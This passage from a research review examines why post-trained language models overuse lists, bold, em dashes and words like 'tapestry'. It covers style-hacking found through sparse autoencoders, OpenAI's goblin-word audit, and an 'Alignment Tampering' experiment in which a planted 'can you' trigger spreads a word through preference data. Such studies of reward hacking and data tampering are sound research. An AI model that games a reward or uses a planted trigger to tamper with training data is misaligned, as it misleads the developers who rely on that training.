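Singhal and colleagues measured surface properties of the answers. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pressure inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to one recognisable thing, such as legal vocabulary or the start of a paragraph. Another language model writes a short description of each feature.

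The researchers froze two of Google's chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and trained only a small adapter. The adapter uses the model's activity at one layer to strengthen, weaken or leave alone each feature. They trained it with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, on UltraFeedback answers relabelled by the reward model ArmoRM. Because the adapter could only act through the features, the researchers could see which ones it relied on.

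The researchers used the language model DeepSeek V3 to sort the features into categories. "Style" covered things such as punctuation, headings, lists, spacing and code layout, while "alignment" covered ideas such as honesty, ethics and safety. They then cancelled the adapter's adjustments to one category at a time and measured the preference loss, which is lower when the model more clearly favours the preferred answers.

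| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment adjustments off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style adjustments off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

A model with no preference, meaning one that assigned both answers in every pair the same likelihood per token, would have a loss of about 5.0 at the settings Ferrao and colleagues used. The 2B adapter was therefore no better than such a model without its style adjustments. Cancelling the style adjustments removed 58% of the improvement from training, while cancelling the alignment adjustments removed about 1%. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", because the adapter lowers the loss through presentation more than through ideas such as honesty.

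The effects were smaller in the 9B model. Cancelling the style adjustments removed about 21% of the improvement, and cancelling the alignment adjustments removed about 6%. More than half of the improvement remained with both off, so most of it depended on features in neither category. A new 9B adapter that couldn't use the style features reached a loss of 2.62, almost as low as the original's. Style therefore seems to have been a convenient but unnecessary way for this model to fit the labels.

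Ferrao and colleagues also found that, per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the 2B model and about five times as much in the 9B model. Under pessimistic assumptions about mistaken labels, the ratios fall to about 22 and 3. These ratios are hard to interpret because features differ greatly in how often they are active. In the 2B model, style features carried roughly half of all feature activity even before training, so it would be surprising if adjusting them had little effect.

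The feature labels are imperfect too. One of the researchers labelled 300 features from each model by hand for each category and compared the labels with DeepSeek's. For the 9B model, DeepSeek had missed 44 of the 67 features the researcher considered stylistic. Many style features may therefore have stayed on when the researchers tried to cancel them all, so the true effect of style in the 9B model could be larger than the figure in the table. However, the style category is much broader than lists and bold. The features that the 2B adapter strengthened most included code comments, mathematical notation, and dashes and em dashes.

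The em-dash feature is interesting because people often complain about dashes in assistants' prose. But Ferrao and colleagues didn't count dashes in the answers, and most answers were too damaged for a count to mean much. With its adapter, the 2B model began its reply to a question about Broadway actors with "Here'sanextensivelist" and went on without spaces. The 9B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 34.7% to 0.2% with its adapter, and its score on school mathematics fell from 75.7% to zero.

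Training without the style features repaired some of this damage. The 9B model's win rate recovered to 5.6% and its mathematics score to 18.6%. The 2B model's win rate rose from 1.0% to 2.9%, but its mathematics score fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that without a KL penalty, the adapter pushed style features to extremes and overwhelmed the content. The partial recovery supports this explanation, though a method that nearly destroys a model's writing may also exaggerate effects that ordinary training would limit.

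An ordinary training run with SimPO had milder effects. Zhang and colleagues counted formatting in Gemma 2 9B's answers to AlpacaEval prompts before and after full retraining with this method. The share of answers with bold rose from 87% to 91%, while the share with lists fell from 79% to 76%. Gemma had already been through post-training and had little room to add bold, so these counts don't show how it acquired the habit. They do suggest that a preference objective can rely on style internally without producing many more lists.

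In the published samples, answers from the adapter trained without style features still have bold headings and bullets, because the frozen chat model produces them. The wording also became more ornate. When asked how American states got their names, the unmodified 2B model wrote of "a fascinating blend" of influences, and the retrained version wrote of "a tapestry of colonial history". This is only one example, but it suggests that preference training can encourage clichéd, ornate phrasing even when it can't use the features for punctuation and layout.

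### Newer and larger models

Researchers were still treating visible formatting as a reward-model problem in 2026. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the number of double asterisks in each answer. Counting the asterisks lets researchers test whether each extra bold phrase earns more reward, which they can't learn by only comparing answers with and without bold.

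In September 2026, Liu and colleagues trained two matched versions each of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others in the same group. One version learned from the original Mistral-7B reward model and the other from a copy that the researchers had edited to reduce its biases. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the edit, but because the edit targeted several biases at once, the comparison can't isolate the effect of lists or bold.

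All the policies in these experiments are small, with at most 9 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to run their online experiments on a 70B model. Size could change the result in either direction. A more capable policy may find it easier to earn reward by improving its content, which would leave less to gain from formatting. But it may also be better at finding whatever the reward model scores highly, including formatting. The two answers from the 70B Tülu model suggest that size alone doesn't prevent the habit, but they can't show whether a larger model acquires it more or less readily.

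## Comparisons of released models

The training experiments show that preference labels can make small models format more. They don't show how much of the formatting in large commercial assistants comes from feedback training rather than from pretraining text, example answers or deliberate adjustment. Outsiders can't retrain those assistants, so researchers compare the outputs of different companies' models, or of a base model and its post-trained version.

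### Twelve models write essays

In February and March 2026, Freeburg asked twelve post-trained models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model wrote both with no further instruction and with an instruction to use only flowing prose paragraphs, without Markdown formatting, headers, bullet points, bold text or lists. Freeburg then counted em dashes and markup features (headings, bullets, bold text and numbered lists). The table gives rates per 1,000 words.

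| Model | Markup, no instruction | Dashes, no instruction | Dashes, told to avoid Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.36 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.03 | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (three topics only) | 0.85 | 3.53 | 0.00 |
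| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The instruction removed visible markup from every model except Claude Haiku 3.5, which kept 0.9 markup features per 1,000 words. On this task, markup was therefore a default that one sentence could turn off. The effect on dashes varied more between models, with a drop of 98% in Claude Opus 4.6 but only 14% in GPT-4.1.

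Freeburg calls the em dash "markdown leaking into prose". On this account, an instruction to avoid Markdown doesn't remove em dashes because they are also ordinary punctuation. The results for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 fit this explanation, but five of the ten models that used dashes cut them by about 80% or more under an instruction that never mentions dashes. Those models may have treated the instruction's phrase "flowing prose" as a request for a plainer style overall.

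Across the twelve models, those that used more dashes also tended to use more markup, as they should if the two habits had a common origin. The rank correlation was about 0.59. But several of the models come from the same company, and there are clear exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 used many dashes and hardly any markup, while Llama 3.1 8B used some markup and no dashes.

These models also use more markup in chat than their essays suggest, because an essay is one of the few requests that clearly call for paragraphs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the Llama 3 8B chat model put lists in more than half of its answers to ordinary prompts. Its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, produced only about two markup features per essay.

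### Forbidding the dash by name

Freeburg gave four of the models a third version of the task, which added the sentence "Do not use em dashes". The table again shows dashes per 1,000 words.

| Instruction | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| No Markdown | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| No Markdown and no em dashes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

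GPT-4.1 still used about four dashes per essay when told to use none. In 5,000-word essays on three topics, its dash rate was 14.03 without instructions and 6.97 with the ban. Claude Opus 4.6's rate in the long essays fell from 12.91 without instructions to zero when the prompt ruled out Markdown.

The first two rows repeat conditions from the main experiment, so they show how much the results vary by chance. The Markdown instruction cut GPT-4.1's dashes by 14% the first time and 29% the second, and DeepSeek V3's by 22% and then 45%. The differences between models are too large for this variation to explain, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

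It's also unclear whether GPT-4.1 has an unusually strong dash habit or is just bad at obeying bans. Forbidding another common mark, such as the semicolon, would help to distinguish these explanations. GPT-4.1 was already an old model when it was tested, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then announced that ChatGPT would obey custom instructions to avoid em dashes. In *The Optionality Trap*, Lamba takes this announcement as a sign of how persistent the habit had been.

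None of these rates exceeds the highest found in human writing. Freeburg counted dashes in eight published essays, about 57,000 words in total, and found between 0.33 and 17.12 per 1,000 words, with an average of 3.23. A reader who sees ten dashes in a page or two therefore can't conclude much from the number alone. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) offers a better measure, the gap between model and human text divided by the typical gap between two consecutive passages of human text. Freeburg's eight essays, whose dash rates differ about fiftyfold, are too few to apply this measure to dashes.

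### One model before and after post-training

Freeburg concludes from the differences between companies that "RLHF is the variable that determines the outcome". But he acknowledges using "RLHF" as shorthand for everything that differs between developers' procedures, including example answers, data selection and default system prompts. Under that definition, the claim is only that something in development after pretraining determines how often a model uses dashes.

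Even this weaker claim depends on the models having had similar dash rates before post-training. Freeburg could check the earlier rate for only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, by running its base and post-trained versions on the same computer with the same ten topics. The base version wrote 8,186 words with 28 markup features and 0.49 dashes per 1,000 words. The post-trained version wrote 9,241 words with five markup features and no dashes. Post-training therefore reduced both habits, the opposite of what one would expect from the RLHF account.

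The result for dashes rests on only four dashes, all in the base model's text. If both versions used dashes at the same rate, this would happen by chance about one time in twenty, and more often if dashes cluster in particular essays. The fall in markup is larger, but the post-trained model's rate differed between experiments. It was about 0.5 features per 1,000 words in this comparison and 1.91 in the main experiment. The base model's rate was 3.4, so the fall is either 84% or 44%, depending on which figure is used.

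Asking a base model for an essay is also a problem because the model may continue the prompt as if the prompt were part of a web page with headings and a list of assignments. Some of the 28 features could come from these continuations.

Llama may also be an unusual case. Meta removed Markdown markers from its web data because they harmed performance, according to *the llama 3 herd of models*, aniketmi's reading notes on Meta's technical report. Freeburg assumes that all twelve models learned from text full of Markdown, but Llama may have seen less of it than its rivals, so a low dash rate in Llama could come partly from pretraining. A before-and-after comparison in a family whose finished model uses many dashes, which Freeburg also recommends, would be more informative.

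Freeburg also acknowledges that dash counts from finished models can't disprove the theory, because it can explain both high and low counts. Under the theory, high counts result from Markdown text and amplification by post-training, and low counts result from suppression by post-training.

### Web text, old books and prestige

Two other explanations for models' use of em dashes compete with the Markdown one. In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke suggests that models learned the habit from old books. He observes that GPT-4o used about ten times as many em dashes as GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.1 used still more. Between those releases, AI companies began scanning printed books for training data. Anthropic started in February 2024, according to court filings, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. The scanned books were probably older than the pirated ones that companies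 had used before, and dashes were most common in English around 1860.

This theory does not easily explain the size of the effect. The study of punctuation that Goedecke cites puts the 1860 peak at about 0.35% of words, or 3.5 dashes per 1,000, compared with 2.5 to 2.75 in recent English. A model that learned only from books of 1860 and copied their average rate would use about a third more dashes than one trained on modern text, rather than ten times more. Seven of Freeburg's twelve models clearly exceeded the 1860 rate. Some old books use far more dashes than the average, such as *Moby-Dick*, which has 1,728, or roughly eight per 1,000 words. But the theory would then have to explain why the models adopted the punctuation of those books and not the rest of their style, a problem Goedecke raises himself. He describes the theory as largely speculation, and it would fail if OpenAI had started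 scanning books before GPT-3.5.

The remaining explanation is the dash's prestige. People associate it with educated writing, so raters may have rewarded answers that used it because they sounded intelligent. Freeburg objects that other prestigious devices, such as semicolons, don't persist in the same way when models are told to avoid them, but the experiments didn't measure semicolon use. Goedecke thinks raters could instead have liked dashes because they sound conversational.

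According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, Altman told a podcast host that his team had added more em dashes because users liked them, and that there were now too many. This is the most direct evidence that users' preferences changed a commercial assistant's punctuation, but the method is unclear from his account. It could have been preference training, edited example answers or both.

Goedecke also tested the idea that the em dash came from the dialect of raters in Africa, where OpenAI hired many of them. In a collection of Nigerian English, em dashes made up 0.022% of words, less than a tenth of the general rate. This is evidence against the idea, although people may type a hyphen where a publisher would print a dash, and raters can like punctuation they don't use.

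These explanations can all be partly true. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), which tracks em dashes in medical preprints, leaves open whether they come from edited professional prose or from a reward for setting ideas off clearly. The cause of stock rhetorical patterns is also uncertain. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) studies the "not X but Y" correction and says RLHF is probably the decisive source, but concedes that comparing human writing with post-trained models can't confirm this. Confirming it would require comparing the base models too.

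### Grammar before and after post-training

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison on a much larger scale in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, but for grammar and vocabulary instead of markup. They collected 12,000 English texts, ranging from academic articles to podcast transcripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, asked it to write 500 more in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the human author's next 500 words.

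Continuing a given text is a fairer task for base models than answering an essay prompt, because they are trained to continue text. The given text also specifies the style, so a model that writes the same way after a chat transcript as after a journal article has the kind of habit this report describes.

The researchers measured 66 features in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and in GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. The post-trained models used present participial clauses, such as "evading Show's heavy blows", two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, like "destruction") 1.5 to 2 times as often. The Llama base models were much closer to the human rates. A simple classifier distinguished their writing from human writing only about 75% of the time, compared with well over 90% for the post-trained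 models.

Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its outputs. The post-trained 70B Llama used "palpable" 47 times as often as people did. The base models mostly overused words by accident. The smaller base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one output repeated the name 308 times.

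The 70B and 8B models changed in similar ways, so using a larger model doesn't avoid the polished, noun-heavy register. The small training experiments had left this question open. Each pair of Llama models began from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining text alone can't explain the change.

Reinhart and colleagues attribute it to "instruction tuning", by which they mean the whole process that turns a base model into an assistant. They add that developers don't document this process well enough for anyone to identify the cause more precisely.

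### Overused words and the people who rate them

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, found a similar change in vocabulary but attributed it to human feedback. They had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words after post-training, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The second increase, of more than 8,000%, is imprecise because 0.6 per million in about two million words is only about one occurrence.

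The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those words more often than the human authors did. This links the change in post-training to the overuse that readers notice. However, some of the words that increased most, such as "radar" and "theanine", only reflect the subjects of a few abstracts.

To connect the overused words with human feedback, Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer them. The post-trained model wrote many versions of 50 abstracts from keywords. The researchers removed versions containing notorious words such as "delve", which participants might recognise, then picked 30 pairs of about equal length in which one version had many of the overused words and the other had few. Because companies often hire raters in the Global South, the researchers recruited 400 participants there, 90% of them from Africa.

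Excluding inattentive participants left 4,039 ratings. Raters preferred the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. Even this small preference is consistent with the theory, because under the rule for the odds it would multiply the odds of the preferred style by about 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by about 15,000 at β = 0.01.

The preference itself is less certain. Juzek and Ward report a significant result from a test that treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received more than 100 ratings. Their model that allows for differences between people and between pairs estimates the rate at 0.524, with a z-value of 33 for the difference from zero. The implied standard error is about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, within the range of chance.

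Participants also did not favor "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. They chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out, as "delve" does. Raters who worked on earlier models, before people learned to associate such words with AI, may have reacted differently. The researchers noticed this pattern only after collecting the data and say it needs further testing.

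They attribute the overuse of these words to feedback partly because they know of no evidence that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes it. But Meta used SFT, rejection sampling and DPO on Llama 3, according to aniketmi, and their comparison of models, like Reinhart and colleagues', shows only the combined effect. Rejection sampling makes the effects of fine-tuning and feedback even harder to separate, because it keeps the best-scoring of several answers and usually trains the model to imitate it, which brings preferences into fine-tuning itself.

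### How a list begins

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) found evidence that fine-tuning on examples, without RLHF, can produce much of the change from base model to assistant. The models it studied are now old, but its method is still useful because it identifies the words where an assistant departs from its base model.

An assistant model first writes an answer, choosing the most likely token at each step. Researchers then give its base model the same question and the answer up to a given point, and check how highly it ranks the assistant's next token. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the assistant's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

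Most of the tokens that the base model ranked lower were stylistic. They included "Thank", "However" and "Remember", as well as tokens that open a list, such as the "1" in "1." and "Here" in "Here are some". The two models mostly agreed on the tokens that carried factual content.

These percentages understate the change in layout. Once an answer contains "1." and a first item, almost any language model will continue with "2.", so those later tokens count as unchanged. A single shifted token near the start can therefore turn the rest of the answer into a list. This fits the finding that the two models' predictions differ most in the opening tokens.

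Lin and colleagues repeated the test on two assistants trained with SFT alone, Vicuna 7B and Mistral Instruct. The share of shifted tokens was similarly low, and many of the same words shifted, including "However" and "Here". A model can therefore acquire this style without RLHF. RLHF may still add something, since the comparison measures which tokens changed and not how often each assistant produced a list.

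Base models also gave assistant-like answers without further training when given a fixed prompt with three example answers, which were written to include enumerated points and a friendly summary. Base models can evidently write in this format already, and post-training makes it the default.

### Telling models apart by markup

If each developer's post-training leaves its own layout habits, an assistant should be recognisable from its layout. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing all the ordinary text in answers with "xxx", keeping only the Markdown, and then training a classifier to identify the model that had written each answer.

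| Group | Correct from markup alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Five commercial assistants | 73.1% | 20% |
| Four smaller post-trained models | 77.7% | 25% |
| The base versions of those four | 38.5% | 25% |

The assistants formatted their answers in clearly different ways. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used no bold type or headings in many of its answers, while GPT-4o often bolded the key points in numbered lists.

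The low figure for base models seems to show that these differences arise in post-training, and Sun and colleagues suggest that base models mostly write plain text, but the two groups had different prompts. The post-trained models answered questions from simulated conversations, while the base models continued passages from web pages. Answers to questions contain lists more often than continuations of articles do. It would be fairer to give both groups the same prompts, such as questions with a few example answers, as Lin and colleagues did.

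Accuracy in this test measures how much the models differ from one another, not how much they format. If every assistant used five bold bullets in every answer, the classifier would do no better than chance, even though the habit would be extreme.

Sun and colleagues also told the four smaller assistants to write plain text without bold, lists or other markup. The models complied, but a classifier given their full answers still identified which model wrote each one 91.4% of the time, down from 96.3% without the instruction. As in Freeburg's essays, the instruction removed the visible formatting but not other traits of the style.

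"Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models" reports two experiments that bear directly on the source of the habits. In the first, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B were fine-tuned on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, two copies of one Qwen base model were fine-tuned, one on answers by Llama and the other on answers by Gemma. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning can thus pass one model's style to another without any preference training of the new model. The experiments measured whole answers, so they don't show how much of the transferred style was formatting.

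### What can be attributed to RLHF

Comparisons within a model family show clearly that post-training as a whole shifted the grammar and vocabulary of Llama models toward the style readers associate with AI, at three sizes from 3 to 70 billion parameters. These comparisons provide weaker and less consistent evidence about markup, because Freeburg's small test found a decrease and Sun and colleagues gave the two groups different prompts.

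Two models built on Llama 3 8B differ widely in how often they use bold. The SFT-only model that Zhang and colleagues started from used it in 0.37% of its answers, while Meta's own chat model used it in about 43%. The prompts may have differed, but a gap this large between models with the same pretraining must come largely from post-training. The two models learned from different example answers, and only Meta's had preference training, so either could be responsible.

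Comparing a base model with its finished version shows only the total change from training. Since changes in log-odds add up across stages, opposite effects can cancel. Suppose SFT on plain essays divided the odds of markup by 20 and DPO then multiplied them by 5. The finished model would use less markup than its base, even though preference training had strongly encouraged it. The decrease in Llama 3.1 8B therefore doesn't show that Meta's preference training discouraged markup, just as the increase in participial clauses doesn't show that raters liked them.

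Comparisons between companies' models provide even weaker evidence. They can show that a capable assistant need not use dashes heavily, and that one developer's models can change sharply between versions, as OpenAI's did between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. To measure how much of a model's dash use comes from imitation and how much from preference training, researchers need copies of the same model saved after each stage of training.

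## What later training does to the habit

A formatting habit can last by surviving later training for another purpose, spreading to requests where nobody rewarded it, or passing to a successor model trained on the old model's answers. Most of the evidence is not about formatting, so applying it here requires some care. In the idealised mathematics, a later training stage whose reward ignores format leaves the odds of formatting unchanged, but real training can differ greatly from this.

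### Goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case of a lasting habit involves word choice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI first looked into it in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI didn't find especially alarming.

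The increase with GPT-5.4 was larger, and this time OpenAI found a source. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" came with instructions to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". They averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

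The instructions could explain part of this, but mentions were also rising from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It compared answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

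The answers in these pairs weren't matched to differ only in the word "goblin". An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was for playfulness. The word itself may have earned nothing, just as lists can gain reward because better answers contain them. The policy would learn to write "goblin" whether or not the word itself earned reward.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. For a rare word, equal proportional rises are roughly equal shifts in log-odds, so the policy changed almost as if the bonus had applied to every conversation. This is good evidence that a style reward can spread beyond the setting it was meant for. It is also consistent with most mentions appearing in Nerdy answers, because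 the same proportional rise adds far more mentions where they were already common.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy answers excluded. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in the data. The reward encourages playful answers, some of which contain a creature, and the policy writes more of them. Developers then put some of the policy's answers into the SFT data, where the model learns the word by imitation. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

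The loop is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report testing it, for instance by training a copy of GPT-5.5 without those examples. GPT-5.5 may also have learned the habit afresh, as well as inheriting it, because it started training before OpenAI had found the cause and its own reinforcement learning may have used the same reward. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. It also added an instruction to suppress these words for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent.

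It is uncertain how far the case applies to formatting. Hardly any request calls for a goblin, so an increase in goblin mentions is easy to recognise as a fault, whereas some of an increase in lists might be an improvement. OpenAI was also investigating its own product, and outsiders can't check the audit. OpenAI does not say that the Nerdy reward came from human raters or from a model fitted to their choices. It might have come from a language model that scored answers against a description of the personality. The case is therefore strong evidence about what a slightly misdirected style reward can do in a commercial assistant, but it is no evidence that people's preferences were to blame.

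### When a model writes its own preference data

Preference data can carry a habit forward too, because developers often collect preferences on answers from the model they are training. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built an extreme example in *Alignment Tampering*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that didn't, about equally often. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

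Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet in 41% of the preference pairs it labelled, only the preferred answer contained the word, while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. Human raters following the same procedure produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels scored answers containing "AI" about 0.6 points higher than similar answers without it. After PPO or DPO, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

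So, as with the goblins, the habit spread well beyond the setting that produced it. The word appeared even in answers to prompts without "can you", where the researchers had not deliberately tied it to quality.

The earlier argument about strong models and lists depended on differences between models, but here the same effect occurs within one model, even with an unbiased judge. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models, all of which favoured answers without the word "AI" when content was similar. When these reward models picked the best of up to 16 answers, "AI" still became more common because the model's better answers contained it. Shapira and colleagues' result about correlated traits would predict this.

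The effect depends on that link. When the researchers made answers with "AI" only slightly better than the others, picking the best of 16 raised the word's rate from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the rate didn't rise. For formatting, then, the effect depends on whether an assistant's formatted answers are better than its plain ones in other respects. That seems likely if its SFT examples were mostly careful answers with careful layouts. But Hahm and colleagues didn't test formatting, and they leave open whether such a link arises in ordinary training.

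They also tested whether the data could pass the habit to other models. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations, checked that these models' better answers did not tend to contain the word "AI", and ran PPO with reward models trained on the biased pairs. The word's rate rose from 10% to 21% in Qwen and from 11% to 15% in Llama. Old preference data can therefore teach a new model a habit, though here much less completely than when the policy's own better answers also contained the word.

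Over five rounds, Hahm and colleagues collected preferences on new pairs of answers written by the best policy so far, added them to the data, and retrained the reward model. By the fifth round, the word spread much more slowly. Both answers in most of the new pairs contained it, so the labels on those pairs no longer raised its reward. Answer quality also improved more slowly.

However, the researchers restarted the policy from the initial model in every round. A developer who continued from the latest policy would have the same uninformative labels and a model that already used the word everywhere. By the rule for the odds, training on those labels would not make the word less common. When nearly all of a model's answers share a habit, comparing them can do little to reduce it.

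### Reward models retrained for another purpose

Developers reuse reward models as well as data. OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX trained further on data that was designed to correct several biases but did not explicitly target format. Zhang and colleagues gave both models the same test, and the table compares their win rates.

| Feature | FsfairX | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 95.5% | 77.5% |
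| Lists | 68.5% | 84% |
| Links | 64.5% | 62% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 30.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 38% |
| Emoji | 15% | 28% |

The preference for bold became weaker but survived. The preference for lists survived and became stronger. Both changes are too large to be chance.

The retraining shifted five of the reward model's six format preferences by more than nine points and reversed its preference for an affirmative tone. The preferred answers in the corrective examples may have happened to contain more lists, though Zhang and colleagues don't trace the cause. A developer who trains a policy with the retrained model might find that it uses less bold and more lists, and it would then appear to have kept one old habit and developed another.

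### Models saved after each stage

The *Tülu 3* release includes checkpoints saved after SFT, DPO and verifiable-reward training, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so anyone with enough computing power could count the lists and bold type in a model's answers after each stage. No one seems to have published such counts, and existing studies of these checkpoints measure something slightly different.

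Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared Tülu 3 with OLMo 3, another open family from the Allen Institute for AI, at each of three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training and verifiable-reward training. Many of the differences between the two models' formatting became pronounced during SFT. By the end of verifiable-reward training, the models differed more often in whether they used headings than they had after SFT, but the density of their lists had become more similar.

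This analysis mainly measures the distance between the two models, which is a poor guide to how either one behaved. The difference in their use of headings could grow because one model started using them or because the other stopped. The analysis does show that the layout a model learns in SFT can change later. But DPO rewards presentation, so only a change after DPO would help show whether a habit survives unrelated training.

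We can't infer how much the last stage affects formatting from other features, because they changed in different ways. A standard measure of the distance in meaning between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO, and only to 0.164 after verifiable-reward training, the last stage. The gap between the models' vocabulary diversity widened at DPO and narrowed again in the last stage.

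In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured style inside the models as the average difference between the internal activity of a post-trained model and that of its base model when both continue similar text. In Tülu and OLMo, this signature was generally strongest at SFT, and what the later stages added depended on the kind of writing. The signature may capture these two models' style poorly, because removing it changed how a leading AI-text detector classified their text less than it did for the other models. Still, both studies suggest that much of the habit comes from SFT in these two recipes, which weakens any account in which it begins with preference training.

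Open checkpoints may also lack some of the habits seen in commercial assistants. *Not X, but When* (2026) examines a phrasing tic in Mandarin, using 12 base, SFT and DPO checkpoints from five open families, including Tülu and OLMo. Ten of the 12 used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, well below the human rate of 0.94. The models the study accessed through APIs used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times. Most of the open models therefore show too little of this tic to test whether it survives later training.

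Developers also choose which checkpoint of a model to release. According to Lambert, the OLMo 3 team chose a final checkpoint with higher mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over others that did best on chat benchmarks judged by language models. Such judges tend to reward formatting, so this choice could have led to a released model that uses less formatting, even without any training against the habit. Choosing by chat scores could have made the habit look more persistent.

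Qiu and colleagues also compared one model a year from each of five open families between 2024 and 2026. Over that period, the models became more alike in which prompts they answered with a list, with the average difference falling by 40%. Their use of headings showed no clear change. List use may have converged because developers trained on similar data or on the outputs of one another's models, or because models became better at recognising when a list is useful. The researchers caution that size and architecture also changed between releases.

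### Rewards that check only the answer

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly what verifiable-reward training does to a format. The researchers pretrained small models from scratch on open data, so they knew which formats the models had seen. One dataset, TinyGSM, solves mathematics problems with short Python programs. OpenMathInstruct1 uses code in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. They then trained the models with PPO on school mathematics problems, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

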